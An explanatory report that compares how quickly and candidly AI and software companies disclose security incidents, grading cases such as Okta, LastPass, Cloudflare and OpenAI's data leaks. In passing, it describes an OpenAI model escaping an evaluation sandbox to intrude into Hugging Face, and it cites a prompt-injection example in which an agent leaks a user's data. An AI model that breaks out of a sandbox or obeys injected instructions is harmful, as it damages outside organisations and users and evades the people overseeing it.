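# How promptly and candidly AI companies report their own security incidents

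## What a post-incident report is and how to judge one

A post-incident report is an organisation's public account of an incident involving its systems, products or models. Software companies have long published these reports, and AI companies now do the same after a data leak, outage or intrusion, explaining what happened and what they have changed since. Most readers mainly want to know how far to believe the report, since the company usually holds the only complete records, chooses what to publish, and has customers, investors and possible lawsuits to consider.

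A long report can still be incomplete. In August 2026 OpenAI published 37 pages on its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out matters that remained undisclosed. A security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) appreciated the publication but thought the details made OpenAI look worse. A frank report of a badly handled incident makes a company look worse than a vague report of the same incident, so anyone comparing companies has to grade the report rather than the incident.

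### Who reads these reports

Users want to know whether the incident affected their data and whether they need to do anything, such as change a password. Business customers need more information. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), written by a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes how customers rely on a cloud provider's disclosures to decide how much risk to accept, where to invest and what to tell their own clients and regulators.

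Victims may not be the company's customers, particularly when its model breaks into another company's systems. They need a direct message that they can recognise as genuine, and a blog post cannot replace it. The Board found that some victims of the Microsoft intrusion mistook the company's warnings for spam and ignored them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats notifying the people affected, informing the public and sharing threat information with other organisations as separate tasks.

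Other companies read these reports mainly for indicators of compromise, technical traces such as a network address or the fingerprint of a malicious file, which they can use to check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. Regulators want facts they can compare across companies, but they do not yet get them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared reporting frameworks from the European Commission, the OECD and a Georgetown University research centre and found that they differ in how much information they request about causes, the systems involved and who was harmed.

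AI companies published most of the reports discussed below by choice. Separately, according to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to authorities, but only for serious events as each law defines them. The deadlines range from 24 hours to 15 days.

### Four kinds of incident

Nelson and colleagues use the definition of a cybersecurity incident in US federal law. It covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violates security law or policy. AI companies' reports cover four kinds of event, some of which do not fit that definition neatly.

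The most familiar kind of security incident is stolen or exposed data. Data can be exposed without an attacker, because a software bug or a badly configured database can show one person's records to another. Readers of the report then want to know whether anyone viewed the exposed data, and the company can answer only if it kept a log of who opened which records.

A supplier breach begins at another firm that holds the AI company's data or provides its software. In the NIST guide's example, an attacker obtains administrator credentials at an online software provider, which puts the data of the provider's customers at risk. The AI company may have made no mistake in its own systems, and it may learn of the breach only when the supplier tells it. But it chose the supplier and decided how much data to share, so a report that only names the supplier is incomplete.

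Service failures include outages and faults that make a model's answers worse while the service keeps running. A failure that no intruder helped cause falls outside the NIST definition, but it still belongs in the comparison. Companies report such failures in much the same form as security incidents, usually with less legal risk, so these reports give some idea of how much a company can explain when it wants to.

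In the newest kind of incident, a company's own model acts on systems that belong to someone else. Three terms are needed to follow these cases. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. In practice, an agent is a model that carries out many steps by itself with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a model under test away from other systems.

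OpenAI explained in its August 2026 technical report that it runs cybersecurity evaluations with certain safeguards switched off to measure a model's true capabilities. Much of the protection then depends on the sandbox. If the agent escapes and does damage, its developer also has the intruder's side of the evidence, including the model's written reasoning, which the victim of a human attacker almost never sees. The developer therefore has more to report than in any other kind of incident, and more reason to be careful about what it discloses.

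### Six dates

Suppose an attacker uses a stolen password to log in to a customer-support database at Larch, an invented AI company. A week later, an automated alert flags unusual downloads, and the engineer on duty closes it as a false alarm. Three weeks after that, a colleague looking into a slow server finds the intruder.

| Date | What it marks | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The intruder's first access, or the first effect of a fault | 2 March |
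| First missed signal | The earliest alert or observation that, acted on, could have revealed the incident | 9 March |
| Detection | The moment staff or tools first recognise the incident | 30 March |
| Notice to those affected | The company's direct message to the people and organisations concerned | 1 April |
| First notice | The company's first public statement that an incident happened | 2 April |
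| Full report | The detailed account with timeline, causes and remedies | 15 June |

Larch can truthfully say that it disclosed the breach three days after detecting it. But its customers heard nothing for 30 days after the breach began, including the 23 days after the alert. They received a full explanation 74 days after the first notice.

Suppose a second invented company, Alder, has an intrusion that starts on the same date as Larch's, and notifies its customers on the same date too. Alder has better monitoring and catches the intruder on 3 March, but then takes 29 days to tell customers. Larch monitored its systems poorly but disclosed promptly. Both companies' customers waited equally long, so a single figure for "how long it took" would hide the difference. Such differences are unsurprising because different people do the work at each stage. Engineers run the monitoring, lawyers and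 communications staff usually have a say in the notices, and investigators may need months to reconstruct events.

Some delay before detection is normal. In the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2025, the median time an intruder was present before detection was 14 days, and 122 days in espionage cases (Kutscher 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and were first alerted by outsiders in the rest. The start date can also be impossible to recover. Kutscher mentions intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in organisations that kept their logs for 90. A company in that position cannot say when the incident began, and admitting this would be more credible than giving a precise date. Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters mark each entry in an initial report as known, estimated or unknown,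 which would be useful in public reports too. They also note that the European Commission's template asks for an "end date" without defining it, so one company might give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped. For that reason, the six dates do not include the end of an incident, and its duration is covered under scope.

The company decides what counts as a missed signal and what counts as detection, so the distinction deserves some suspicion. If an engineer understood on 9 March that someone had broken in, but managers did not accept this until 30 March, the company detected the break-in on 9 March, even if its timeline gives the later date. Calling the engineer's discovery a missed signal would cut three weeks from the reported delay.

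A company can miss a signal without being careless. Nelson and colleagues point out that there are generally a great many potentially adverse events and that anomalies often have innocent explanations. The alert that mattered stands out only afterwards. A company shows candour by publishing the date of the missed signal at all. OpenAI did so in August 2026 and conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

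First notices and full reports can share a page. OpenAI (2026) added dated updates to its first notice of 21 July, and the last update points to its findings of 26 August. Dated updates let readers see what the company claimed at each stage, which they couldn't do if it rewrote the page without dates.

### Four tests

Every company's reports can be compared on four tests: speed, technical detail, honesty about root cause and admission of scope. A root cause is an underlying failure without which the incident would not have happened. Scope means which systems, data, people and outside organisations the incident affected, and for how long.

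| Test | Good | Middling | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, counted from detection | Those affected and the public hear within 7 days, and a full report follows within 90 | Either notice takes 8 to 15 days, or the full report takes longer than 90 days or never comes | Either notice takes more than 15 days, or the company admits an incident it knew about only after outsiders expose it |
| Technical detail | A specialist can follow the sequence of events, with times, and check other systems for the same traces | The route in and the repair are clear, but times or traces are missing | General phrases such as "unauthorised access" |
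| Root cause | The company names underlying failures, including its own decisions and missed signals, and marks what is uncertain | The company names the immediate fault and stops there | The company gives no cause, blames only outsiders, or leaves a known error standing |
| Scope | Numbers for people, systems and outside organisations, a duration, and a statement of what the logs cannot show | Categories without numbers | Silence, or minimising words when the company knows of more |

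The grades do not add up to a single score, because a quick, vague notice may be all a user needs to change a password but useless to another company's security team.

The day counts used to grade speed are conventions. Fifteen days is the longest of the statutory deadlines mentioned above, and the other figures are round numbers. The grade excludes the time between an incident's start and its detection because that measures monitoring rather than candour, but the figure should be reported beside the grade. Reporting quickly can conflict with reporting accurately, and the usual way to ease this conflict is to report in stages. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that an initial report contain only what the reporter can reasonably provide, with detailed causes to follow. The other three tests therefore apply to the fullest account the company has published. A first notice that already contains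 a timeline, causes and remedies also counts as the full report.

Technical detail is better measured by what a specialist can do with a report than by the report's length, though a large gap in length is at least suggestive. In late July 2026, Hugging Face published 23 pages on the same intrusion for which OpenAI offered an update of seven bullet points (Fortune, 2026). According to the NIST guide, investigators should establish the sequence of events and which assets each event involved, and a public report can follow the same outline. Indicators of compromise help, but Kutscher warns against relying on them alone because attackers change their infrastructure quickly. A description of how the intruder behaved stays useful for longer. For agents, Ezell and colleagues list activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools as the evidence an investigator needs. Companies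 have fair reasons to withhold some of this, such as users' privacy or a flaw that hasn't been repaired, but readers still learn something if a company says what it is withholding and why.

Root cause is the hardest of the four to grade from outside. Ezell and colleagues, borrowing from accident investigation, treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. Their example is an agent that reads a web page containing hidden hostile instructions and then sends a user's private data to a stranger. One cause is the page, and another is the developer's failure to screen what the agent reads, which may itself stem from a decision about testing or staffing. A report that mentions only the hostile page is accurate but omits everything the company could have done differently. The researchers also note that public incident databases seldom include the sensitive material, such as an agent's written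 reasoning, that would show which causes were at work. Sometimes the company does not know either. When an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering, the company could write only that several changes may have combined to produce the effect. A company should not be marked down for honest uncertainty like this.

False certainty should count against a report. The Cyber Safety Review Board documented a clear case outside the AI industry. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how intruders had obtained one of its signing keys, the secrets its systems use to confirm users' identities. Soon afterwards it determined that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It told the Board about the inaccuracy in November but did not correct the public page until March 2024, more than six months after publication. Microsoft considered the errors "not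 material". The Board disagreed, persuasively, because customers who think a company has found the cause will also think it has fixed the problem. It recommended that cloud providers state what they do not know as well as what they know, and promptly correct significant errors. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the 2026 intrusion, similarly argues that correcting a report is not a failure of reporting if the correction is dated, but that changing it silently would be.

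Misleading wording does the most damage when it describes an incident's scope. The Record described cases from 2024 in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors, faulted four technology firms for playing down intrusions. Avaya had written that the intruder reached a "limited number" of email messages, although it knew the intruder had also reached 145 files. Unisys had presented the risk of a breach as hypothetical when it already knew of two. Both statements would earn the bottom grade because each company left out what it knew at the time.

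Companies can also underestimate an incident honestly, and this is common. Nelson and colleagues call the size of an incident one of the most challenging things to determine, and warn that investigators who check only the systems they already know about will tend to find too little. The phrase "no evidence of access" is therefore reassuring if the company kept complete logs and searched them, but close to meaningless if it had no logs to search. In the Microsoft case, the US Commerce Department could not examine earlier activity in its own mailboxes because nobody had collected the detailed records. An outside security firm, Wiz, also concluded that the stolen key could open many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. Few reports by AI companies have had this kind of outside check, so a good grade for scope often means only that nobody has yet contradicted the company.

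## What security companies are expected to publish, and what they do publish

Public post-incident reports grew out of documents that engineers write for one another. One influential guide to writing them is *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. It defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps staff took to limit or fix it, its root causes and the follow-up work meant to prevent a repeat. Google's teams decide in advance which events need one. Common triggers include an outage that users notice, any data loss, and a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to find the problem by hand.

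Google writes blameless postmortems, which look for causes in systems and processes and do not blame individuals. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The idea comes from healthcare and aviation. Google avoids blame because engineers who expect punishment keep quiet about mistakes, and the company then can't fix the causes. Google describes an engineer whose software release took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer reversed the release immediately, and received two bonuses and a round of applause from thousands of colleagues.

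A blameless report can still be blunt. It has to identify the actions that led to the incident and the services that need work. Blamelessness also doesn't excuse a company from discussing its management's decisions, because blameless reports are meant to reveal causes of that kind.

US government guidance has moved towards earlier reporting. The previous edition of the NIST incident guide put lessons learned at the end of the process, which Nelson and colleagues say was realistic when incidents were relatively rare and teams usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 edition advises organisations to share many lessons as soon as they identify them. It still calls for an after-action report at the end, covering the incident, the response, the recovery and the lessons, and advises investigators to look for underlying or systemic causes.

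Neither Google nor NIST expects an organisation to publish all this. Google normally circulates its postmortems among its own engineers. NIST tells organisations to keep investigation records confidential, and asks only that their public updates explain what the organisation is doing to recover and to prevent a recurrence. The standard for public disclosure therefore comes mostly from the companies that have chosen to publish full postmortems.

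Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, are handled under a different convention called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds one tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days), and then publishes. NIST expects organisations to have a process for receiving such reports. Secrecy makes sense because publishing early could help attackers before users have a repair. After an intrusion, the attacker already knows about the flaw, so there is less reason for secrecy, and a company can usually announce the intrusion straight away.

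NIST also recommends that organisations give outsiders a way to report suspected incidents, and that they take those reports seriously. It gives the example of someone reporting that one of the organisation's computers is attacking theirs.

### What a good report contains

Google has senior engineers check a draft postmortem before it circulates. They ask whether the team kept the important data, assessed the impact completely, looked deeply enough for the root cause, planned suitable repairs and told the people concerned. Those questions, NIST's guidance and the better published examples suggest that a good public report contains:

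- a short opening that tells readers what happened, whether it affects them and what they should do
- a timeline with clock times, starting before detection
- how the organisation found out, including whether an outsider had to tell it
- the impact in numbers, preferably with totals for comparison
- the chain of causes
- the repairs, with finished work kept apart from plans
- indicators of compromise, if there was an intruder
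- wrong turns in the investigation, and questions that remain open

Wrong turns and open questions are the easiest things to leave out of an incident report, because readers won't know that anything is missing. A company that includes them probably did not edit the report mainly to look good.

### Two reports published the same day

On 18 November 2025, many websites showed error pages for about three hours because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that relays and filters web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) published a full explanation that evening, as the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) noted.

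One of Cloudflare's products scores each visit to a website by how likely it is to come from an automated program. The scoring model reads a file listing the traits to examine, which Cloudflare rebuilds every few minutes and sends to every machine in its network. At 11:05 that morning (all times are UTC), engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits. The software could handle at most 200, and it crashed when the new file exceeded that limit.

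The change had reached only part of the database at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing. Staff thought they might be under attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. They stopped the bad files at 14:24, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

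Cloudflare's report includes the faulty database query, the code that crashed and a screenshot of the internal chat in which staff worried about an attack. Cloudflare could have left out that mistaken theory without anyone noticing. The report is less complete on scope, since it describes how each service failed but does not give the number of customers affected. It is also slightly inconsistent, probably due to haste, and gives the start of the failures as 11:20 in the opening but 11:28 in the timeline.

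An outage with no intruder is the easiest kind of incident to be frank about. TanStack, which maintains free software components that web developers build into their sites, was just as fast after an attack. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Installing one ran a hidden program that collected passwords and keys and tried to spread to other packages the victim maintained.

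An outside researcher posted an analysis at about 19:50. The maintainers acknowledged it at about 20:00 and announced the attack publicly at about 21:00, an hour after detection. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) is dated the same day.

TanStack's timeline starts on 10 May, when the attacker began preparing, 26 hours before the malicious packages appeared. TanStack identified three weaknesses and explained why none would have been enough alone. An automated process ran code that a stranger had submitted. That code could leave tampered files in a store that TanStack's release system also used. The release system then picked up the files while it had permission to publish, and the malicious program used that permission. TanStack admitted that it had never audited the automated process, although the danger of this setup had long been known, and that it had no alerts of its own on what it published.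 According to heise's *After cyberattacks* (2026), TanStack conceded in a later post that it had been too careless.

TanStack also included a section on luck, which few companies would think to write. The attacker's program happened to break TanStack's automated tests, which made the attack easier to spot. A more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The report then lists ten open questions, including how many people had downloaded the malicious versions. It is otherwise precise about the scope. The researcher's first list had 14 packages, and the maintainers scanned all 295 of theirs before settling on 42. This report, too, shows a sign of haste, because the summary credits one outside researcher with the discovery and the timeline credits another.

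Companies that used the packages, including OpenAI, then had to publish notices of their own. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, took longer than TanStack and checked more. It published its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) on 23 June, almost four weeks after finishing its internal investigation. It had also given Mandiant access to its logs for an independent audit. TanStack's users needed to know within hours which passwords to change, but Grafana Labs' customers needed a reliable answer about whether the intruder had reached their data. Both schedules are reasonable, as long as a company taking the slower one has already given a first notice.

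### One breach, reported by two companies

Okta manages sign-ins for more than 18,000 business customers. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files in its customer-support system. Some were recordings of browser activity that customers had uploaded to help Okta diagnose problems. These recordings can contain session tokens, which let whoever holds them act as a logged-in user. The intruder used stolen tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

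Okta disclosed its breach quickly after detecting it. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), written by the company's chief security officer, gives a day-by-day account. Okta's staff traced the unauthorized access to an account in the support system on 16 October. Okta alerted its customers on 19 October and the public on 20 October, and published the causes on 3 November, 18 days after detection.

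The delay came earlier. One customer, 1Password, had reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and Okta's investigators suspected that 1Password itself was the victim of malware or phishing. Another customer, BeyondTrust, made a similar report on 2 October, and a third did so on 12 October. Opening a file from within a support case creates one type of log entry, and opening it from the system's general file list creates another. For 14 days the investigators missed the second type, and they found it only after BeyondTrust gave them a network address that the intruder had used. Okta deserves credit for publishing these details, which are embarrassing for the company but useful to other investigators.

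Okta's statements about scope were much worse. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported that in October Okta spoke of a "very small number" of affected customers. Okta's first public notice (2023) told customers that if the company had not contacted them separately, there was "no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets". On 3 November, Okta put the number at 134 customers, or less than 1%. On 29 November, 40 days after the first public notice, KrebsOnSecurity reported Okta's revised account, which said the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system.

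Okta found this mistake itself. In a statement quoted by Duo, Bradbury said that staff had recreated the reports the intruder ran and noticed that one downloaded file was larger than the copy they had generated earlier. The file listed all the support system's users. Names and addresses are far less dangerous than a session token, though they help attackers send those people convincing fake messages. Customers would reasonably have taken the October assurance to mean that the breach did not concern them, though it may have been literally true, since a contact list is neither an "environment" nor a "support ticket". Okta could have said that it had found no sign of other customers being affected and was still checking.

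In explaining the cause, Okta reported that an employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop and saved the password of a service account (one used by software rather than a person) to it. Okta said the password was most likely exposed when the employee's Google account or personal device was compromised. KrebsOnSecurity relayed the journalist Dan Goodin's fair objection that one employee's mistake should not be enough to breach a network, and that Okta should have protected the account with more than a simple password. Okta never named the employee, but its explanation gives one person's mistake more attention than the company's decision to let a single password give access to so many customers' files.

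Cloudflare was one of the five customers whose sessions the intruder took over, so its reports can be compared with Okta's. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) wrote that Cloudflare detected the intruder on 18 October, more than 24 hours before Okta notified it, and contained the incident before the intruder could gain lasting access. They urged Okta to act on customers' warnings and to disclose breaches promptly.

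That was too optimistic, because Cloudflare had failed to replace four of the credentials exposed in the Okta breach. Staff wrongly believed that nobody used them. In mid-November an intruder used them to get into Cloudflare's internal wiki, its bug database and later its source code. An automated alert revealed the intruder on 23 November, nine days after the intruder first probed its systems, and Cloudflare had ended the access by the next day.

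Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (2024) is one of the best public accounts of an intrusion. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, three of the company's executives, gave exact counts with totals. The intruder opened 202 of 194,100 wiki pages and 36 of 2,059,357 bug-tracking tickets, and viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories. The intruder also gathered 76 of those 120 repositories into archives on a Cloudflare server. Staff couldn't tell whether the archives had left the network, so they treated them as stolen. Cloudflare took the blame for failing to replace four credentials and explicitly cleared the suppliers whose products they belonged to. CrowdStrike, an outside security firm, made its own assessment and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. The report ends with indicators of compromise for other companies caught up in the Okta breach.

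Cloudflare's report appeared on 1 February 2024, 70 days after detection, and refers to no earlier public notice, so it gets the bottom grade for speed. Other victims of the Okta breach could have used the report's indicators in November. Cloudflare mentions working with colleagues in industry and government, so some organisations may have received the information privately. It could also argue that its customers had nothing to do in the meantime, because the intruder reached no customer data. The report may also be partly promotional, since it credits the limited damage to the kind of security tools Cloudflare sells.

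### LastPass's staged admissions

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores a customer's passwords in an encrypted "vault". On 25 August 2022 it announced that an intruder had taken source code and technical information from its development systems, but said it had seen no evidence that the intruder had accessed customer data or vaults. It repeated this assurance on 15 September, after an investigation with Mandiant. On 30 November it said that someone had used information from the August theft to reach "certain elements" of customers' information. On 22 December, 119 days after the first notice, it disclosed that the intruder had copied a backup of customers' vaults. The passwords in the backup were encrypted, but the website addresses stored with them were not.

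LastPass did not explain how this had happened until around the beginning of March 2023. The intruder had compromised the home computer of an engineer who was one of four people with access to the necessary keys. According to the company's final timeline, the intruder was active in its cloud storage from 12 August to 26 October, so LastPass gave its September assurance while the second theft was under way.

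Nothing in this sequence shows that LastPass knew the truth in September. The company had investigated its developers' systems and found that the intruder had left them, but it also reassured customers about their vaults. This error endangered customers with weak master passwords, because whoever held the backup could keep guessing those passwords while the customers did not know to start changing the passwords stored inside. Okta's mistake exposed people to more convincing phishing, while LastPass's put some customers at risk of having everything in their vaults stolen. Both companies reported in stages, as good practice recommends, but their early reports gave reassurances that their investigations could not yet support.

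### Ordinary practice, and the lawyers' part in it

Even these two weak cases are more informative than the average breach notice. The Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit that helps victims of identity crime, counted 3,158 data compromises in the United States in 2024, using official notices, company statements and news reports. In its figures for that year and the first half of 2025, roughly two-thirds of breach notices did not say how the attack had happened. State laws require many of these notices, but those laws generally focus more on what data the company lost than on how an attacker got in. The figure therefore shows that companies usually volunteer very little when they are not required to explain an attack.

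Part of the explanation is legal. In *Lessons Lost*, a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2023, Woods, Böhme and colleagues examined how insurers and lawyers influence incident response. They interviewed 69 experts, collected data on the commercial relationships between insurers, law firms and investigators, and tested their findings in an online workshop. They found that cyber insurers send work to a small number of investigation firms, push down the fees and appoint lawyers to direct the technical investigators. Those lawyers often advise the investigators not to write down recommended repairs or produce a formal report, and restrict access to any documents that exist. The interviews show that experienced practitioners regard this as common, but they can't establish how often it happens across all breaches.

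The lawyers are trying to preserve legal privilege, which lets a client withhold certain communications and documents from opponents in court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. A breached company therefore often has its outside law firm hire the investigators, so it can argue that their findings were part of its legal defence. Without that protection, customers suing the company could obtain the investigators' account of what it did wrong.

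Courts do not always accept the argument. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach to customers who were suing it. Lawyers had directed the work, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar services and had shared the report with dozens of employees, four regulators and an accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. After such a ruling, a cautious lawyer will want the report to include fewer recommendations and go to fewer people, or perhaps not be written at all. Engineers who never receive the findings cannot learn from them, and the people drafting the public account have less information to use.

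Legal privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers, but it doesn't make the underlying facts secret. A company can publish when an intruder entered, which alert staff missed and what it changed afterwards, while keeping its lawyers' advice confidential. Cloudflare did so after an intrusion it attributed to a foreign government. Okta offered the forensic report by its outside investigators, Stroz Friedberg, to customers and partners but not to the general public. Legal risk is a reason to word reports carefully and limit speculation, but it can't justify leaving out the cause altogether.

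AI companies should therefore be compared with both records. A vague notice from an AI company isn't evidence of unusual secrecy, because most American breach notices are vague. But the typical notice is too low a standard for companies that have large engineering staffs and ask the public to trust systems outsiders can't inspect. Although TanStack had no alerts on its own releases, it published what caused the attack, where it had been lucky and what it still didn't know on the day the attack happened.

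## OpenAI's reports on data incidents, 2023 to May 2026

Five incidents from these years that exposed OpenAI's data or put its software at risk are now public. OpenAI announced four. The New York Times revealed the fifth, more than a year after OpenAI's executives told staff about it. The table shows how OpenAI's account of each incident scored on the four tests.

| Incident | Start | First notice | Speed | Technical detail | Root cause | Scope |
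|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug | 20 March 2023 | 21 March 2023 | Good | Good | Middling | Middling |
| Staff forum intrusion | Early 2023 | None before the press report of 4 July 2024 | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Mixpanel breach | By 9 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | Middling | Poor | Poor | Middling |
| Axios compromise | 31 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | Middling | Middling | Good | Good |
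| TanStack attack | 11 May 2026 | 13 May 2026 | Middling | Middling | Good | Middling |

### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

On Monday 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw titles they didn't recognise in their list of past conversations. According to the BBC's *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories* (2023), one user posted a photo on Reddit that included the title "Chinese Socialism Development" and conversations in Mandarin. OpenAI temporarily switched the chatbot off after hearing of these reports.

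OpenAI's *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), the status page for the outage, said only that the service was down and that chat histories were missing. Staff posted eight updates over about ten hours, and none mentioned that people had seen other users' data. Sam Altman, the chief executive, first disclosed the exposure on Twitter on Tuesday. According to NBC Connecticut, he said that a bug in an open-source library (a freely available software component) had let a small percentage of users see the titles of other people's conversations. The security company Bitdefender reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg the substance of the conversations was not visible.

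OpenAI published its full report, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, by 24 March, when CoinGape's *OpenAI'S Investigation Report On ChatGPT Bug* (2023) summarised it. Four days is very fast for a report that explains a fault well enough for a programmer to follow.

OpenAI kept copies of users' information in Redis, a fast temporary store, so that it didn't have to query its main database for every request. Its servers shared a pool of connections to the store. A server would take a connection, send a request, read the reply and return the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection and went to the next request that used it. The leftover data was usually of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and one user saw another's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI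 made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests.

OpenAI also admitted to a wider exposure than it had on Tuesday. Users might have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation as well as its title. The bug may have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. Other subscribers could have seen these subscribers' names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of their card numbers. Some of this appeared on the page for managing a subscription, and some went out in confirmation emails that reached the wrong people. OpenAI said both kinds of exposure might have happened before 20 March, although it had confirmed no such cases. It had already emailed the affected subscribers. Vumetric's *A bug revealed ChatGPT users' chat history, personal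 and billing data* quotes the email, which plainly told them that another user might have seen their billing information.

OpenAI said it discovered the payment exposure through deeper investigation, which was a reasonable explanation. It was less open about the conversations, because it did not mention that its spokesperson had given the press a different account three days earlier.

OpenAI's account was also incomplete on the cause. It acknowledged that OpenAI's own server change had set off the problem, but did not say what the change was for or why testing had missed the effect. The repairs it listed included new checks that data from the store belongs to the user who asked for it. With such checks in place, the library's bug would probably have produced error messages instead of a privacy breach, so their absence mattered at least as much as the bug, but OpenAI never described it as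 a cause. The account also omitted that users had noticed the exposure and posted about it.

OpenAI may have announced too soon that the library's bug was fixed. A developer commenting on *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation*, a critical post on the flyingpenguin blog, could still reproduce the problem in the latest version and thought it affected more kinds of request. OpenAI's new checks presumably protected ChatGPT's users, but other companies using the library had no such protection.

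Another commenter on that post objected to the 1.2% figure and demanded "real numbers of real users". The complaint is justified, because OpenAI did not publish how many subscribers were active in those nine hours, so readers could not turn the percentage into a number of people. OpenAI could have given that number, since it wrote that it had combined several sources of data to identify the affected users precisely. Regulators later counted 687 affected users in South Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*, and 440 in Italy, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025).

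The Korean and Italian regulators both faulted OpenAI for failing to notify them of the leak. The Korean commission fined it 3.6 million won, or less than $3,000, for not reporting the leak within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The commission imposed no penalty for the bug itself because its technical reviewers concluded that OpenAI had not neglected the protective measures generally expected of it. The Italian regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million for several alleged violations of European data protection law, including the failure to notify.

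The Court of Rome annulled the Italian order in March 2026. It ruled that the case should have passed to the Irish regulator once that regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) emphasises that the court did not examine the allegations, so it remains unsettled whether OpenAI broke the law by not notifying the Garante. The Korean fine shows that a company can tell the public quickly and still miss a regulator's deadline.

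### The staff forum intrusion

In another incident in early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The New York Times revealed the incident on 4 July 2024. OpenAI had not reported it publicly before then (Fortune, 2024).

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) reprints the Times article, which relies on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. They said the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the incident at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but decided not to tell the public. The company also did not contact the FBI or other law enforcement.

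The same two people said the executives kept quiet because the intruder had stolen no information about customers or partners. The executives also saw no threat to national security, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

The first reason is close to ordinary practice, because breach notification laws mainly cover personal data. The stolen details also may not have been especially dangerous. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the Times that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm to society.

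The second reason is much weaker. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Some employees had similar fears. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn't tell us* summarises their argument that if a private individual could get in, so could a foreign adversary. That is right even if the executives had correctly identified the intruder, because anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it. It is also unclear how confident the executives could be about the intruder's identity, since the FBI was better placed than OpenAI to look for links to a foreign government and OpenAI did not ask it to.

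Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company disagreed with Aschenbrenner's description of its security and of this incident, which it had "addressed and shared with our board" before he joined. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the stated reason was leaking other information but the real motive was political. Bourgeois denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. He had a grievance against the company, but his argument about foreign adversaries doesn't depend on his motives.

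Telling the board was worthwhile because directors can insist on fixes, but it did not help other AI companies that might have faced the same intruder, or customers deciding whether to trust OpenAI with their secrets. Bourgeois's reply did not explain how the intruder got in or what OpenAI had changed, so the incident gets the lowest grade on every test.

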